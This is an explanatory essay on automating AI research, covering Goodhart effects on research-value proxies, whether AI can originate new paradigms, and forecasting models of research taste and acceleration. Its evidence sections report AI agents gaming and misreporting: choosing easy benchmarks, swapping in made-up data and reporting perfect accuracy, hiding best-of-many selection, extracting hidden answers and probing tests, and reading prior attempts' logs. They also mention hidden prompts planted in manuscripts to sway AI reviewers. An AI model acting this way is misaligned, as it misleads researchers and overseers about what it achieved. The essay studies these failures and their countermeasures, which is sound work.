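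Even at a low price, a wide search works only if the candidates include some good ones and differ enough that they don't all fail together. The score must also measure what the lab wants, and agents must not be able to raise it by other means. The result has to hold outside the test, too, and the April method's didn't when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Even when all these conditions are met, returns fall as agents use up the easier improvements. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes Tom Cunningham's argument that a lab may therefore do best to spend on agents first and then on people.

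Problem selection rarely meets these conditions, because nobody knows v. Agents could answer all three questions the researcher with the Zulu data considered: how to filter out spam, how to divide the training budget and whether German helps with Basque. She would then have three results but no common score for comparing them, so she would still need a judge to decide which one mattered.

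## What goes wrong when proxies of research value are optimized

A lab that searches through thousands of ideas needs to score them. Nobody can measure research value directly, so the score has to be a proxy, such as citations, reviews or benchmark results. A proxy can be informative until people or machines start trying to raise it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control.

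### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It describes four kinds, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart effects come from noise. The idea with the highest score is usually both good and lucky, so its value is lower than its score suggests. If value and noise follow bell curves around zero with variances v and w, an idea with a score of s has an expected value of

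s × v / (v + w).

Suppose ideas' true values average 0, and both the true values and the noise in a single run have variance 1. One idea scores 3 in a single run, so its expected value is 1.5. Another averages 2 over four runs, which cuts the noise variance to a quarter, so its expected value is 1.6. A lab that takes the highest score would pick the wrong idea. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes's rule supplies the correction. To apply it, though, a lab has to know how noisy its scores are.

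Extremal Goodhart effects occur when optimization leads to cases unlike those in which the proxy worked. The citation-trained judge that Tong and colleagues built learned from the abstracts of real papers. A generator trained to maximize its scores could write abstracts that no researcher would have written, for example by claiming large gains from five fashionable methods at once. The judge's accuracy on real papers is weak evidence of its accuracy on these. Scoring the same abstract repeatedly doesn't help, because the judge will make the same error each time.

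Causal Goodhart effects occur when an action raises the proxy without affecting the goal. Suppose a breakthrough makes new discoveries possible in a field and attracts many researchers who cite each other. Papers in the field then contain more new knowledge and receive more citations. Someone who moves there for the citations will be cited more even if her own paper adds nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a judge model may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its scores then produces long answers that are no better.

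Adversarial Goodhart effects require another party with different goals. An author who expects an AI reviewer can keep rewriting a paper until its score rises, without running another experiment. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, cites controlled studies in which this worked. It adds that a higher score for the same science doesn't prove manipulation, because the new version may just be clearer.

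### When stronger selection makes things worse

If errors are heavy-tailed, selecting more strictly can lead to worse choices. Suppose 10% of ideas are worth 10 units and the rest are worth nothing. An idea's score is its value plus an error of at least 1, and the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x². If a lab keeps only the ideas that score above t, and P(x) is the chance of an error above x, the share of good ideas among them is

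0.1 × P(t − 10) / (0.1 × P(t − 10) + 0.9 × P(t)).

| Minimum score | Ideas that pass | Share of these that are good |
|---|---|---|
| None | all | 10% |
| 11 | 1 in 9 | 93% |
| 20 | 1 in 308 | 31% |
| 50 | 1 in 2,400 | 15% |
| 100 | 1 in 9,800 | 12% |

A score above 11 is strong evidence that an idea is good, since few worthless ideas score that high, but a score above 100 is almost no evidence. To score above 100, a good idea needs an error above 90 and a worthless one needs an error above 100, and errors of those sizes are about equally rare. If the errors followed a bell curve, the larger error would be far rarer than the smaller one, and the share of good ideas among those above a given score would keep rising towards 100% as that score increased.

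Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If value and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, then raising the threshold far enough brings the average value of the selected ideas back to that of all ideas. They acknowledge that value and error don't seem to be independent in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error also determines whether too much optimization is useless for the goal or harmful to it.

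The outlook is less bleak because the value of research is heavy-tailed too. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) notes that the result depends on whether value or error has the heavier tail, so an extreme score could still be more likely to come from a great idea than from a large error. Kwa and colleagues examined two judge models trained on human preferences and found scores consistent with light tails. Experiments may be more prone to extreme errors than judge models, because a single bug that leaks the answers can make a useless method look perfect.

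### Evidence from automated research

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for such problems in The AI Scientist v2 and a similar system, Agent Laboratory. They invented a task, classifying sequences of colored shapes by a hidden rule, so that the underlying models couldn't have seen it in training.

To test for benchmark picking, they gave each system a list of 20 datasets under random names and asked it to choose four. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four datasets on the list, which is a careless way to choose but doesn't favor its own results.

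To test for data leakage, the researchers secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples wrong labels, so a sound method should score at most about 80% or 70%. They found no sign that either system had looked at the test data. But in five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, and three of those runs reported 100% accuracy. Some of the resulting papers didn't mention the change of data.

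Both systems also use an internal score to choose which experiment to pursue or report. The researchers gave this scoring step five candidate experiments, then the same five with their test results reversed, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49% of 200 trials, compared with none before the reversal, and Agent Laboratory chose it in 10%, compared with 1%. Test results selected this way overstate performance. The problem arises because the software reveals test results too early, so it should be easy to fix. Both systems also used models that are now old.

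Newer agents still report results misleadingly. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents disclosed this in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the selection. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no misrepresented results in their two shadow evaluations.

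Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open problems. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed an AI judge's integrity check. People traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. Many of these may be bookkeeping errors rather than attempts to look good. Agents also invent data. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) describes logs in which agents responded to failed code by generating placeholder data and reporting results as if the analysis had worked.

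Novelty ratings are another proxy, and generated papers can score well on them without being novel. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 AI-generated proposals and papers. The experts judged that 36% copied a method directly or borrowed much of it without credit, and the source papers' authors confirmed this for 24% of the documents. In one proposal, a "resonance graph" was another paper's weighted adjacency matrix under a new name. That proposal was one of four examples published by Si and colleagues, whose reviewers had rated the model's ideas as more novel than people's.

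Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism, which may have raised the plagiarism rate, and they had no human-written documents for comparison. The generating system also had a filter that searched for similar papers and discarded proposals that matched one. Such a filter leaves in the copies that are disguised well enough to escape it. In a separate test on deliberately plagiarized proposals, this kind of filter caught 51% with one model and 69% with another. Both models caught about 89% when given the source paper, so most of the difficulty was in finding that paper.

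Cheating can also make an AI system's research ability hard to measure. The evaluation organization METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

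Counting the model's cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. That interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of these figures robust. A cheating attempt doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly, and no scoring rule can recover that information.

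### What speed and volume change

Human researchers optimize proxies too. Their careers depend on publications and citations, and the literature contains many errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of roughly 250,000 statistical results in psychology that found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Some researchers have also tried to game AI reviewers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 preprints that contained hidden instructions for them. One defense was that these were traps for reviewers who used AI improperly, but the instructions consistently served the authors' interests.

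Automation makes it much easier to try another analysis. If an analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive, three independent analyses have a 14% chance of producing at least one, and a hundred have a chance of more than 99%. Analyses of the same data aren't independent, so the chance rises more slowly in practice, but an agent can run hundreds in the time a person needs for a few.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI agents different personas and had them analyze immigration data that 42 human teams had already studied. The agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of human teams with different ideologies. The analyses can all be defensible, so someone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing which analysis to report.

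Reviewers can't keep up with the extra papers, and Wang, Li and colleagues expect this to increase the use of AI reviewers. An author may wait months for a few human reviews but can query an AI reviewer as often as needed to learn what it rates highly. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that code that is easy to produce usually leads to progress in software because programs have to pass strong tests, whereas testing many scientific claims requires a new experiment. Agents are easier to police than people in one respect, because their logs can preserve every analysis they run, while a researcher who tries 20 analyses and reports one may leave no record of the other 19.

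### Countermeasures

Held-out tests use data that played no part in choosing a method. They catch lucky results, as long as nobody then uses the held-out scores to choose methods. In Anthropic's experiments, the agents' methods passed some of these tests and failed others. A held-out test can also have the same flaw as the proxy, so picking one that resembles the real goal takes taste. For example, new citation data would not correct for fashion, because fashion raises those citations too.

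Audits work better with complete records. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah had a language model check projects for the four faults they had studied (benchmark picking, leakage, misuse of metrics and selective reporting). Half of the projects contained the fault it was checking for, which the researchers had sometimes inserted by hand. The model was right 51% of the time with the paper alone and 74% with the logs and code as well. With all three, it caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. At those rates, if only 10% of projects were faulty, fewer than a quarter of the ones it flagged would be.

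A narrower check can be more reliable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that traces a paper's numbers to the experiments that produced them. Human labelers confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it certified only 23% of all the numbers, and most of the uncertified numbers that people checked were also traceable. A person therefore needs to check any number the program doesn't certify. Tracing numbers requires no taste because it doesn't involve judging whether the experiment was worth reporting.

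Replication is powerful when its errors are independent of those in the first test. In the worked example, only 12% of ideas that scored above 100 were good. If the lab tests these ideas again with an independent error and keeps those that score above 11, 94% of the remaining ideas will be good. But worthless ideas that scored well because of a bug will pass again if the second test uses the same code. Replication also costs money, and it takes experimental taste to choose which results to repeat and which experiment would separate the rival explanations.

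Using several judges helps for the same reason, but only to the extent that their errors differ. Comparing judges can also reveal how arbitrary a standard is. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge recheck 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as the first, although both judges ranked the agents' developers in the same order.

Waiting longer before judging research would reduce the rewards for short-lived fashions and for results that nobody can repeat. It would also make feedback on research value even scarcer, and authors could still optimize for whatever measures the later judges use. Another proposal, from *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, is to have agents run and log many plausible analyses so readers can see where the reported one falls among them, though someone still has to decide which analyses are plausible.

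A lab can also optimize a proxy less, and in reinforcement learning developers commonly do this by penalizing a model for moving far from its original behavior. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, because a model can get a huge average reward by very rarely producing an output with an enormous score, while otherwise hardly changing. A reward with an upper limit avoids that problem. Tong and colleagues train their idea generator on such a reward, a win rate that can't exceed 1, but the judge's preferences can still be wrong.

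If the lab in the worked example treated all scores above 11 as equal and picked among those ideas at random, 93% of its picks would be good. To set the limit at 11, the lab would have to know roughly how large a real gain can be. Experienced researchers use this kind of knowledge when they search for a bug behind a result that looks too good.

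## Whether AI can originate new paradigms

Researchers can tell whether a gain is too good to be true only if their field has agreed on what to measure. Occasionally that agreement changes. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, called the shared concepts, methods and standard problems of a field its paradigm. In 1962 he distinguished normal science, which works within a paradigm, from revolutionary science, which replaces one. *Transformative research focus considered harmful* describes normal science as a discipline's slow advance without breaks in its theory.

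Researchers also judge success by the standards of their paradigm. Two astronomers who both accept Newton's laws can settle a dispute about an orbit by calculating it and then observing the planet. Supporters of competing paradigms may disagree about which facts need explaining and what a good explanation looks like, and so lack a common standard. This matters for automation because AI systems have done their best research where someone had supplied a way to score the results.

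### What special relativity added

In the late nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it by sending light along two perpendicular paths of length L and back. If the Earth moves through the ether at speed v and light travels through it at speed c, the trip in the direction of motion should take

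(2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²)

and the trip across it should take slightly less,

(2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²).

Michelson and Morley found no difference between light's round-trip times along and across the Earth's direction of motion through the ether. Hendrik Lorentz defended the ether theory by proposing that objects moving through the ether shrink in the direction of travel by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²). Multiplying the expected time along the direction of motion by this factor gives the time across it, so the expected difference disappears.

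In 1905, Albert Einstein instead started from two principles. The laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and so is the speed of light in a vacuum. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, an Asimov Press essay from March 2026, points out that the two theories at first explained the known data about equally well. They also shared an equation for the time of an event as measured by a moving observer:

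t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here t and x are the event's time and position for an observer at rest. According to *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), Einstein's predecessor Henri Poincaré treated t′ as a fictitious time, while Einstein took it to be time itself.

A system scored on its predictions would have had no reason to prefer Einstein's version. Einstein's version had the advantages of making the ether unnecessary and leading physicists to new results, including the equivalence of mass and energy. A physicist who chose it in 1905 had to give up absolute time, a concept everyone used, before most of these benefits were visible.

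### Why prediction may favor more of the same

Djajadikerta worries that AI will lead to "hypernormal science", in which predictions within current theories keep improving while scientists become worse at asking new kinds of questions. Most machine-learning systems learn by reducing their errors on data whose variables people chose beforehand. In the 1850s, William Farr mapped cholera deaths in London and found many more of them on low ground, which he blamed on bad air collecting there. But the low districts were also closer to the contaminated Thames. An AI system trained on Farr's records could have predicted which districts would suffer most in the next outbreak, but the records did not include a waterborne microbe as a variable.

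This example shows the limits of the records more than the limits of AI, since a person with only Farr's tables couldn't have found the microbe either. Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch used microscopes and cultures. An agent that can order new measurements could in principle add the missing variable, if it suspected one was missing.

A better example is an experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues, in which the data did contain the answer. According to Djajadikerta, they trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws, and it predicted orbits very accurately without acquiring any representation of gravity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, adds that the model produced a different law of gravity for each solar system, all of them wrong. Accurate prediction evidently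 doesn't require the right concepts. But this was a specialized predictor, and an agent that can reason about its own results might notice that one law should cover every case.

Djajadikerta's other argument is that an AI system would probably rate a new paradigm poorly. A system that generates its own hypotheses also has to rate them, and the available methods, such as simulated peer review, mostly favor consistency with accepted science. Djajadikerta cites some evidence that research is already narrowing. In a study of 41 million papers, scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. AI may not have caused all of these differences, since scientists whose topics already have plenty of data are more likely to use it.

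Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, goes further and argues that language models are structurally unable to invent a theory like general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity. His argument relies on the philosopher Charles Peirce's three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but has no mechanism for abduction.

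His main evidence is that Einstein had almost no prediction errors to learn from. Experiments had confirmed one of the foundations of Newton's theory of gravity, the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers explained with a hypothetical planet called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its errors would have had hardly any to reduce. A system rewarded for compressing data would probably have added Vulcan too, because one more planet takes far less space to describe than curved spacetime. Einstein instead imagined a person falling freely from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing.

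However, Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the theory of electromagnetism, and could derive general relativity if it started from Einstein's assumptions. It might even have avoided one of Einstein's mistakes. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them because of a false assumption about weak gravitational fields, which delayed them by two years.

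These concessions leave choosing assumptions as the only step a model couldn't do. Zahavy has no experiment showing that it couldn't, and a system that deduces consequences quickly might do it by trying many sets of assumptions. He also thinks this step requires a simulated physical world in which a system can act. He cites AI researcher Yann LeCun's related criticism that current systems lack the internal world models needed to reason about physical reality. Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, so it has little bearing on mathematics or machine learning, where a program can manipulate the objects of study directly.

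### Whether recombination is enough

New paradigms can contain a lot of old material. Charles Darwin took ideas from Charles Lyell's geology and from Thomas Malthus's economics of competition for resources. The models that Chen, Zhao and Cohan tested were much more likely than people to propose connecting separate lines of work, and Djajadikerta agrees that AI could look for such connections on a scale no person could match. The philosopher Steve Fuller is more optimistic. In *The next scientific revolution won't come from scientists*, he argues that AI could bring about a revolution by mining the large share of research that nobody reads, without waiting for a crisis of the kind Kuhn described. But there are far more possible connections than useful ones, so somebody still has to recognize which ones are useful.

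Recent results in mathematics are the best evidence that AI can do more than imitate. In May 2026, an AI system disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. According to 张, Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced small new abstractions instead of finding the answer by brute force. He adds that it still combined ideas from the existing literature and made no leap comparable to Einstein's.

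A person posed the question in that case and in the other Erdős problems that AI has solved. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs in October 2026. A proof of an old conjecture can introduce a new concept, but a problem being solved isn't evidence that its proof introduced one. Gangloff could not predict a definition's later use from its form, so it is too early to say whether any of these proofs contains an important new concept.

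In a research roundup, Anthropic (2026) describes a physics result with a similar division of labor. People identified the problem, and an OpenAI model found a simpler, more general formula. Anthropic writes that the paper would have been interesting even without the formula.

A machine might do better at choosing between paradigms if it could score theories on something besides prediction. Mullainathan suggests scoring them on simplicity and on how much they explain. Djajadikerta describes AI Feynman, a program that looks for the simplest equation that fits a dataset. It recovered all 100 equations in a test drawn from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software recovered 71. But people had already chosen the variables and cleaned the data, and the equations were already known. A theory can also be simple and wrong, as J. J. Thomson's model of the atom was. It described the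 atom as a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it, which fitted what physicists knew at the time.

### TasteVal's novelty labels

Jaffe and Sherburn looked for new ideas in TasteVal, where models direct experiments on fixed problems. They had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and label each of 540 submissions that models had chosen as their final answers, 30 from each of 18 models. They also labelled the human experts' final submissions.

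| Label | Meaning | Share of experts' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe | 20% |
| Composed | Combines published components in a new way | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of a published component | 8% |
| Invented | Contains a structural component that isn't in the literature | 0% |

None of the 540 model submissions counted as invented. Jaffe and Sherburn also labelled about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful tenth of runs and found no inventions. More successful runs tended to have more composed and modified submissions. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol, with at most one in 30 for any earlier model.

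If the submissions are independent, finding no inventions in 540 model submissions means, with 95% confidence, that models invent something less than about 0.6% of the time on these tasks. The experts' percentages fit a total of only 25 submissions, and no inventions in 25 would be consistent with any rate up to about 11%. The test therefore can't show whether experts invent more often than models.

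The tasks gave neither group much reason to invent anything, because a run allows only 40 hours of computing and rewards any improvement in the score. The label "invented" is also stricter than it may seem. The Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, relied heavily on attention, which earlier networks already used, so a judge in 2017 might have called it modified rather than invented.

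### Training a model on the past

Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test, which is to train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The model has to learn from old text alone, because a current model can't just be told to forget everything after 1911. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) says that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), up to 20% of the texts from some models contained giveaways, such as a remark that something was not yet known in 1914.

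Several groups have trained such models. 张 reports that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained one, Machina Mirabilis, on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that had puzzled physicists. When asked about the photoelectric effect, it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, and it often imitated the language of its sources. Hla had also given it Einstein's elevator thought experiment, which Zahavy considers the hardest part of discovering general relativity. Someone who knows the right answer can also easily pick out one promising sentence from many poor ones.

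*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues tried to filter out later material, but facts about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany still got into the model. Such facts can come from modern introductions to old books or from books with wrong dates. Newer text-recognition software can also add modern facts while transcribing old pages, and older software makes so many errors that training on its output is only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to train talkie to hold conversations, which they acknowledge affects its behavior.

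*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking models about 2,344 dated historical events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff reveals a leak. But a model could fail every question about later wars even if its training data included a modern footnote on relativity.

A failure by these models would be weak evidence about current AI. Talkie is far weaker than frontier systems. When shown examples of computer code, it and similar models could write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to discover general relativity, so even a very good system might need thousands of attempts. A success would be much more informative, provided that no later text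 had leaked into the training data and the testers hadn't pointed the model to the right problem.

Testing models in invented worlds avoids the risk that past discoveries have leaked into their training data. In *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), the British research agency ARIA asks whether models can infer new rules or only derive things from what they have already seen. It gives agents simulated worlds whose rules they have to discover by experiment. ARIA found that in early runs some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead. The setup still reveals that there are rules to find. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wants a test of whether a model "sees and questions what everyone else missed", and suggests using a recent discovery that the model can't know about.

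### The disruption index

Another approach is to wait and see how later papers cite the work. The disruption index measures whether a paper displaces the research it builds on. Let F be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. Then

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both the new paper and its references, and 20 cite only the references, D is 0.4. A value near 1 means researchers have stopped citing the earlier work, and a value near −1 means they cite it together with the new paper.

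Critics object that D depends heavily on reference lists. A paper whose references are missing from the database has a B and an R of zero, so it scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity had no reference list, so it would get the highest possible score even if it had been a minor contribution. Reference lists have also grown longer, which gives later papers more chances to cite both a paper and its references, and so lowers D. An AI system rewarded for a high D could raise its score by leaving out its sources. Citation habits can also change without a change in concepts, and the index takes years to settle.

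### If most progress is incremental

Anthropic replies that AI advances mostly by scaling things up and fixing what breaks. It names the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models as exceptions, and says such ideas arrive years apart. On this view, a system that never originates a paradigm could still automate most of the work.

Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures could give models the judgment to choose the problems that matter. If they can't and progress stalls, restarting it might require a replacement for the Transformer. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly suggest that progress on TasteVal may slow if further gains require novel ideas.

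The reply is about how often new paradigms arrive, but what matters is how much of the later work depends on them. Suppose each major idea supports K years of incremental work at the old pace, and a new one arrives every T years, with K greater than T. If AI makes the incremental work s times faster but doesn't affect the arrival of major ideas, the long-run speedup is the smaller of

s and K/T.

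For example, if an idea supports ten years of work, a new one comes every five years and AI works ten times faster, then AI uses up each idea in one year and waits four years for the next. Research as a whole goes only twice as fast. Progress can therefore be rapid for a while even if new paradigms are rare, but the faster the incremental work goes, the sooner it requires a new idea. Nobody knows how much work an idea supports in current AI, but it is probably a lot, since researchers are still improving Transformers nine years after their introduction.

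New ideas might also arrive faster. Kuhn thought that revolutions depend on long periods of normal research, and AI could make those periods much shorter. People could also supply the major ideas, since a field needs few of them. But a lab would still have to recognize a good one. A new architecture usually has to compete with an old one that thousands of experiments have improved, so it may well score worse at first. An automated search that keeps only the highest scores would then discard it, unless a person or system with research taste saw that it deserved more work.

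## Research taste in models of AI acceleration

Forecasts of how fast AI research will go once machines do most of it depend partly on how good the machines' research taste will be. Forecasters have therefore had to quantify this taste, and they disagree about how quickly it will improve.

### Taste as work left to people

The simplest approach treats taste as work that machines can't do, so Amdahl's law limits the total speedup. If setting direction takes 5% of the work, research can become at most twenty times faster.

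Thomas Kwa uses this rule in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). AI automates a fraction f of the research tasks, so people can concentrate on the rest and get 1/(1 − f) times as much done. But research also needs computing power. With L people and computing power C, the rate of research is

R = (L / (1 − f))^a × C^c.

Kwa's ranges imply that a is between about 0.1 and 0.35. If a is 0.25, automating 95% of the work makes labor 20 times as productive but research only about 2.1 times as fast (20^0.25), because the lab still has the same number of chips.

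Better direction also helps if it makes each experiment more valuable. A lab that learns twice as much from each experiment makes progress twice as fast with the same people and chips. In this example, doubling taste speeds up research about as much as automating 95% of the work, and doing both makes research 4.2 times as fast. The twentyfold cap limits how quickly a lab gets through its projects, so it doesn't apply to gains in how much the lab learns from each one.

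Kwa leaves this effect out. His median forecast is still that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in 2032, and he concludes that current trends would produce extremely powerful AI even without superhuman taste. But he treats early taste as continuous with the planning in coding, so f includes at least some of it. If setting direction takes 5% of the work, a lab can't automate 99% without automating at least four-fifths of the direction-setting, so the forecast depends on AI taking over much of this judgment.

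### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model treats research taste separately from coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner built it at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes three stages in which AI first automates all of a company's coding, then matches the taste of the company's best researcher, and then improves itself without human researchers.

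The model measures AI capability by effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by software efficiency, S. Software efficiency improves through experiments, and the number of experiments a company can get through, its experiment throughput, is

X = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here K is computing power for experiments and L is coding labor, both adjusted for diminishing returns, and α sets their relative weight. Quadrupling the number of coders roughly doubles L, and doubling the computing power raises K by about 57%. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155. Because ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. With unlimited coding labor, L^ρ falls to zero and X levels off at α^(1/ρ) × K. The height of this ceiling is very uncertain, and the developers' 90% interval for how much unlimited coding would speed up research runs from 2 to 201 times.

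Taste, T, multiplies the throughput:

research effort = T × X

The rate at which software efficiency improves is then

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × T × X,

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Doubling T doubles the rate of progress, even when a shortage of chips has made extra coders nearly useless.

A company's T is the average taste of its researchers after AI has replaced everyone with worse taste. An AI with median taste would replace half the researchers but raise the average by only about 12%. Once AI surpasses the best researcher, the company's taste rises as fast as the AI's. Kwa, who summarized the equations in a comment on the December post, suspects that a plain average undervalues the best people, because they can set directions for everyone else. One of the developers replied that they had meant to replace the plain average but ran out of time.

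### Extrapolating to nine standard deviations

The model needs a figure for how much taste varies among people. *AI 2027* put the gap between a company's median and best researchers at about threefold. The newer model assumes that taste is lognormally distributed and sets the median at 1. A researcher 3.1 standard deviations above the median, about one in a thousand, has a taste of 3.70. For someone z standard deviations above the median,

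T = 3.70^(z/3.1).

Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.53. This is close to the 1.6 that Sinatra and colleagues' data imply for a physicist's personal factor, though that factor includes more than taste.

The model assumes that AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles, even after it passes the best people. The developers define a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the top human is twice the top human's lead over the median. Such a researcher would be 3.1 + 6.2 = 9.3 standard deviations above the median, with a taste of 3.70³, or about 51.

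Kwa says he has no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median could find research ideas 50 times better. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in a billion billion would be that far up, so the question can't be answered from human data. The best available idea may not be 50 times better than the ones people already choose. The model partly accounts for this by slowing the growth of taste as it approaches an upper limit. But the returns could also be larger above the human range, because the first system to surpass people might see good ideas that nobody had been able to find. Kwa adds that a superhuman researcher might learn to run experiments with less computing power, in which case the formula for throughput would no longer hold.

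If Sourbut is right that taste is a stock that loses value, taste depends on which experiments a system has recently seen as well as on its effective compute.

Even within the human range, the evidence for exponential growth is weak. The developers cite a survey with 12 responses, which they say to take "with a huge grain of salt". To check whether a standard deviation adds as much taste near the top as lower down, they compared the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researcher with the gain between the median and the top. The median ratio was 1.01 if the respondents were thinking of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if they were thinking of 100. Exponential growth predicts a ratio of 1, so the answers are consistent with it. But they are a few people's opinions, and no experiment has measured the spread in taste.

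### When better taste sustains acceleration

The developers call it a "taste-only singularity" when AI research keeps accelerating through better taste, without extra coding or computing power. This becomes possible once AI does all of the research.

Suppose software efficiency doubles while everything else stays fixed. Ideas are now harder to find, which divides the growth rate of software efficiency by 2^β. But the AI also has better taste, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^m, where m is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. Growth therefore accelerates if

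m > β.

Each doubling of taste then takes b times as long as the one before, where

b = 2^(β/m − 1).

In the median case of the December 2025 version, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so b is about 1.2 and each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the last. The table shows how the outcome changes with m if β stays the same and the first doubling takes a year. Five doublings make taste 32 times better.

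| m | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.248 | 1.21 | 7.5 years |
| 0.315 | 1.00 | 5.0 years |
| 0.65 | 0.70 | 2.8 years |

The last row has about the same b as the median case of the *AI 2027* model. With Lifland's parameters, 38% of the newer model's simulations have a taste-only singularity, and 17% are at least as fast as that row.

The value of m depends on how widely research taste varies among people. If AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations of taste per doubling of effective compute, a wider spread makes each one worth more, and m rises in proportion to the logarithm of the spread. If the top researcher's taste were about 5.3 times the median instead of 3.7, m would be 0.315, enough to reach the threshold in the median case. A survey of a dozen people is too small to rule out an error of that size.

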